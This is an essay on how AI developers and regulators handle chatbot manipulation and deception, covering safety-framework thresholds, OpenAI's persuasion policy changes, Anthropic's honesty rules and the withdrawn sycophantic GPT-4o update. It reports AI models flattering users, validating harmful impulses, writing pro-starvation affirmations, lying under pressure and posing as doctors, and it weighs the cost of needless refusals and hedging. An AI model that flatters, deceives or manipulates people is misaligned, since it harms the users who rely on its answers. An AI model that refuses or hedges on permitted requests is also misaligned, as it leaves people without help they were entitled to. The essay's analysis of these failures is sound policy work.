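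One reply to the objection is to require disclosure instead of banning speech. Article 50 lets people publish a deepfake as long as they label it, which leaves the audience to judge. But labeling requirements can also go too far. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election material. Christopher Kohls had brought the case after making a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required text was so large that it would have filled his screen. The EU's guidelines avoid this problem by letting artists label their work in a way that doesn't spoil it.

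The EU's rule requires significant harm, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The requirement also makes it harder for an official to punish an answer about tax policy just for leaving out an argument. Removing it would protect people's autonomy better but give regulators more control over what chatbots may say. A narrower rule could avoid some of this conflict by covering only what a company says about itself, such as whether its "doctor" exists.

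Some lawyers question whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, since no person chose the words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, so a ban on chatbots discussing a disputed treatment could infringe the rights of a patient who asked about it, even if the chatbot has no rights of its own.

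## How developers weigh these harms in release decisions

No law specifies how often a chatbot may mislead its users, so developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is honest enough to release. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it. OpenAI relies mainly on usage rules and on monitoring after release, and Anthropic tries to train its models not to manipulate people.

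### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

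A pharmacy chatbot that poses as a doctor to sell more expensive tablets falls far below this level. It may change customers' behaviour systematically, but overpaying by £3 isn't severe harm. A model that could persuade millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic might reach that level.

Before the first release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each level. It also sets an alert threshold meant to give some warning before a model reaches that level. The company treats a model below the level as an acceptable risk. For a model that has reached it, the company must add safeguards, write a safety case (a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get internal approval before release. The company may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

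Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation among other risks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the framework's threshold for that risk, even though in the company's own trials it was much better than a set of cards at getting people to switch funds.

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security against theft of models that reach this level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That argument is reasonable for stolen models but less reassuring for harms such as a loss of trust in real doctors, which also develop slowly and could weaken the defences the company is counting on.

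The April 2026 version of the framework added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The new tier covers weapons and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. Most of the manipulation researchers have measured so far would fall in that gap, though Google has other safety policies that apply outside the framework.

The level also concerns what a model can do, which may differ from what it will try to do. The research group FAR.AI tested the latter, and in August 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in a later round GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. A company can evidently have a formal threshold and still release a model that makes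 such attempts, though one test of extreme topics can't settle which company is most careful.

Like Google DeepMind, xAI groups manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses all three as "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use to help or to harm.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI treated persuasion as a potential source of catastrophic harm well before Google DeepMind did. OpenAI listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

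OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. One is that the harm must be "severe", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and cites this definition, but it doesn't discuss the other four criteria, so the assessments below are only one reading.

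| Criterion | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Arguably yes, for example through propaganda that leads to mass violence |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, since trials measure changed opinions but not what a society does next |
| Severe: thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars | Hard to show for any one model |
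| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, because propaganda is old, though AI makes it cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or impossible to put right | Often not, since people can correct false beliefs |

OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and gave the example of its work on standards for recording where images and videos come from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace tracking: limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

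These measures mostly address propaganda. A ban on political campaigning doesn't affect a gym whose chatbot makes members feel guilty about leaving. The Model Spec could, but only if training makes the model follow it, which someone has to test.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the update. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems get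 closer to posing it.

A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously. He said handling persuasion through terms of service seemed reasonable because it is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

His point about measurement is only partly right. Google DeepMind has since shown that a developer can run large trials, but their uneven results would make it hard to choose a single limit. OpenAI's argument about severity is better, since nobody has shown that a model's persuasion has caused harm on the scale OpenAI describes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI is considering only present models. He thinks OpenAI regards the danger as mundane and reversible, and he doesn't expect it to stay that way.

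#### The return of manipulation in 2026

OpenAI's rules began covering manipulation again in May 2026 through a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and it gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

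In its framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines three tiers for each. It defines no tiers for manipulation, the fourth risk. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice, which calls for measurable tiers and a decision before release.

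OpenAI has a point about influence operations, because investigators can spot a thousand accounts posting the same message, while a test of the model alone can't show who will use it or how. But monitoring for coordinated campaigns won't detect a model that flatters each user separately, since that flattery isn't part of a campaign.

OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would develop the framework further, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described changes to monitoring, security and alignment and didn't mention persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI has no such level for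 persuasion, so a very persuasive model couldn't trigger the same response.

### Honesty as part of a model's character

Anthropic puts most of its rules on honesty in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The standard is higher than most people expect of one another. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it talks to. This includes telling white lies and deliberately creating a false impression with technically true statements, such as praising a fund's returns while leaving out its risks. Anthropic doesn't include honesty among the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but describes it as close to one.

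The constitution allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, and it forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

Businesses can't switch off some of these rules. A pharmacy may give Claude another name and personality, but it may not have Claude deny being an AI to a customer who sincerely asks, or use false urgency against the customer's interests, such as a false midnight deadline for buying tablets, even if the tablets are good. The rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude can still write a one-sided essay on request or play a doctor in a user's story.

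The constitution also tells Claude that unhelpfulness, including needless refusals and caveats, does real damage. But it ranks ethics, which includes honesty, above helpfulness when the two conflict.

None of this guarantees that a model will follow the constitution, so Anthropic also has to test the model. Its tests of Claude Mythos Preview measured how prone the model was to lie under pressure, accept false premises and invent the contents of files. They didn't measure how much the remaining falsehoods affect people, and the constitution sets no minimum score for release.

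### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company had to withdraw it within days, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the release decision.

OpenAI meant the update to be fairly subtle. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

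| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users, compared with the existing version | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
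| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to follow progress than to stop a launch.

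OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good metrics outweighed a few people's unease. It released the update because users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the update had been trained to earn, so a good result was unsurprising. If a van driver pressed thumbs up because the chatbot had told him he was fine to drive, the answer would count as a success in both the training and the trial. The expert testers were the only people in the process who judged the answers by some other standard.

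Delaying a minor update by a few weeks to find out what was bothering the testers would probably have done OpenAI little harm, while a mistake would reach the roughly 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

#### How OpenAI withdrew it

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

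OpenAI says that besides complimenting people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and it wrote them.

OpenAI reacted quickly, partly because the fault was easy to notice. Users complained publicly that the chatbot praised everything they wrote. If an update had instead made the model leave out warnings about side effects slightly more often, few people would have noticed, and the update could have stayed in use for months.

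#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could only measure them indirectly and user trials looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes try a model with volunteers before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

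OpenAI's commitment to let human judgement stop a launch addresses the actual mistake. But it doesn't define how much sycophancy is too much, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the crudest flattery, but someone can be satisfied for years with an answer that misled him, as the driver was with his imaginary doctor.

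The company safety frameworks would probably not have caught this GPT-4o update. OpenAI's framework applies to an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and Google DeepMind's calls for a new assessment of a later version only if the model has become materially more capable. The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic but no more capable of anything dangerous, and neither framework treats that kind of change as a reason to reassess a model.

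### Small harms to very many people

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody has measured how often it misleads them on something that matters, such as a medicine, a contract or a vote. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000 users each week, it would mislead 120,000 people a week, or about 6.2 million cases a year.

Perhaps no single case would count as severe. If each person lost $100, the total would be $12 million a week, or $624 million a year. Each would have to lose about $16,000 for the total to reach $100 billion a year, the low end of the range in OpenAI's definition. The company's newer framework gives a lower figure, $1 billion or more than 50 deaths, but it refers to damage from a single incident, and these losses would come from millions of incidents.

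Deaths could go unnoticed in the same way. If one in 2,000 of the misled people died as a result, 60 people would die each week, or about 3,100 a year. That reaches the number of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the deaths would happen in different places and have different causes, and most of the families would never learn that a chatbot had been involved.

The benefits are also spread thinly over a huge number of users. If one in 100 users gets an answer each week that helps with something equally important, that is 12 million people, or 100 for each person misled. Now suppose OpenAI could make ChatGPT cautious enough to halve the number of people misled, but the cautious version would refuse to answer, or give answers too hedged to be useful, for 1 percent of the people it used to help.

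| People per week (invented rates) | Existing version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Misled on something that matters | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Helped with something that matters | 12,000,000 | 11,880,000 |

The cautious version spares 60,000 people from being misled but leaves 120,000 others without a useful answer. It is better only if being misled is, on average, more than twice as bad as going without one. That is plausible for a driver who asks about drowsiness, because without an answer he may still read the leaflet. It is less plausible for someone who describes the early signs of a stroke and gets only a suggestion to consult a professional.

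The effect of a refusal also depends on where people turn next. Some will ask a pharmacist, but others will use a search engine, and in NPR's test search engines failed to correct foreign propaganda more often than chatbots did. Adding the same caveat to every answer has a drawback too, because people learn to ignore it.

Developers can sometimes reduce these harms without making a model less helpful. If a chatbot stops making up medical licence numbers, hardly anyone loses a useful answer. Teaching it to mention a tablet's main side effect makes its answers both safer and more helpful. The choice is harder when the model can't tell whether its answer is right, or when the same frank answer would help one person and mislead another.

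Developers also get more feedback about benefits than about harms. People who like an answer say so at once, with a click. Someone misled by an answer may never find out, and someone who got a refusal can't know what a good answer would have told her. A company that relies on the feedback it receives will therefore underestimate the harm from both misleading answers and refusals.

### Thresholds, balancing and near-absolute rules

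A fixed threshold usefully commits a company before it has a finished model it wants to sell. If the company publishes the threshold and the test results, others can check its decision. Thresholds suit dangers that are rare, severe and reasonably measurable, which is why companies developed them for weapons and cyberattacks.

Developers' capability thresholds handle small, widespread harms badly. A model just below Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation counts as acceptable however many people it misleads. A company could instead limit the rate of some behaviour, for example to one false credential in 100,000 conversations. That would work for credentials, which testers can look up, but less well for appeals to fear, because human raters can't agree on what counts as one and a developer could meet the limit by adopting a lenient definition.

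Weighing the harms and benefits of each release avoids this rigidity. A company can take account of people who need a frank answer, and it can accept more errors in a tool for writing fiction than in one for checking medicines. Companies probably have to use this approach to decide how much a chatbot should hedge.

But the result of weighing harms against benefits depends on who does it and what they consider. When OpenAI weighed the evidence on the GPT-4o update, it favored the evidence it could count. A developer also earns money from a popular model, while the people the model misleads bear most of the losses. A company could even justify manipulation this way if it believed that frightening people into healthier habits did more good than harm.

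Anthropic's constitution sets a near-absolute rule against deceiving users. Claude may not pose as a doctor to sell tablets, even if the tablets would save the customer's life. Nobody has to estimate the harm or wait until someone is hurt before the rule applies. This fits the view that deceiving someone is wrong regardless of the consequences.

Requiring AI assistants to be honest is less dangerous than it first seems, because an assistant can withhold information without lying. If a violent man asks where his former wife is living, for example, the assistant can refuse to tell him.

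A rule against deception is weaker against harm that nobody intends. A model that sincerely treats a sedating tablet as harmless doesn't break the rule when it tells a driver to go ahead. Someone also has to decide whether a chatbot is playing a part or speaking sincerely, which is the issue in the dispute over Character.AI's psychiatrist.

A rule for a model's conduct can't by itself settle when to release the model. Claude Mythos Preview lied in nearly 5 percent of cases in a test designed to elicit lies. A company that refused to release any model that ever lied would have nothing to release, so even a company that tells its models never to deceive anyone has to decide how often a model can do so and still be released.
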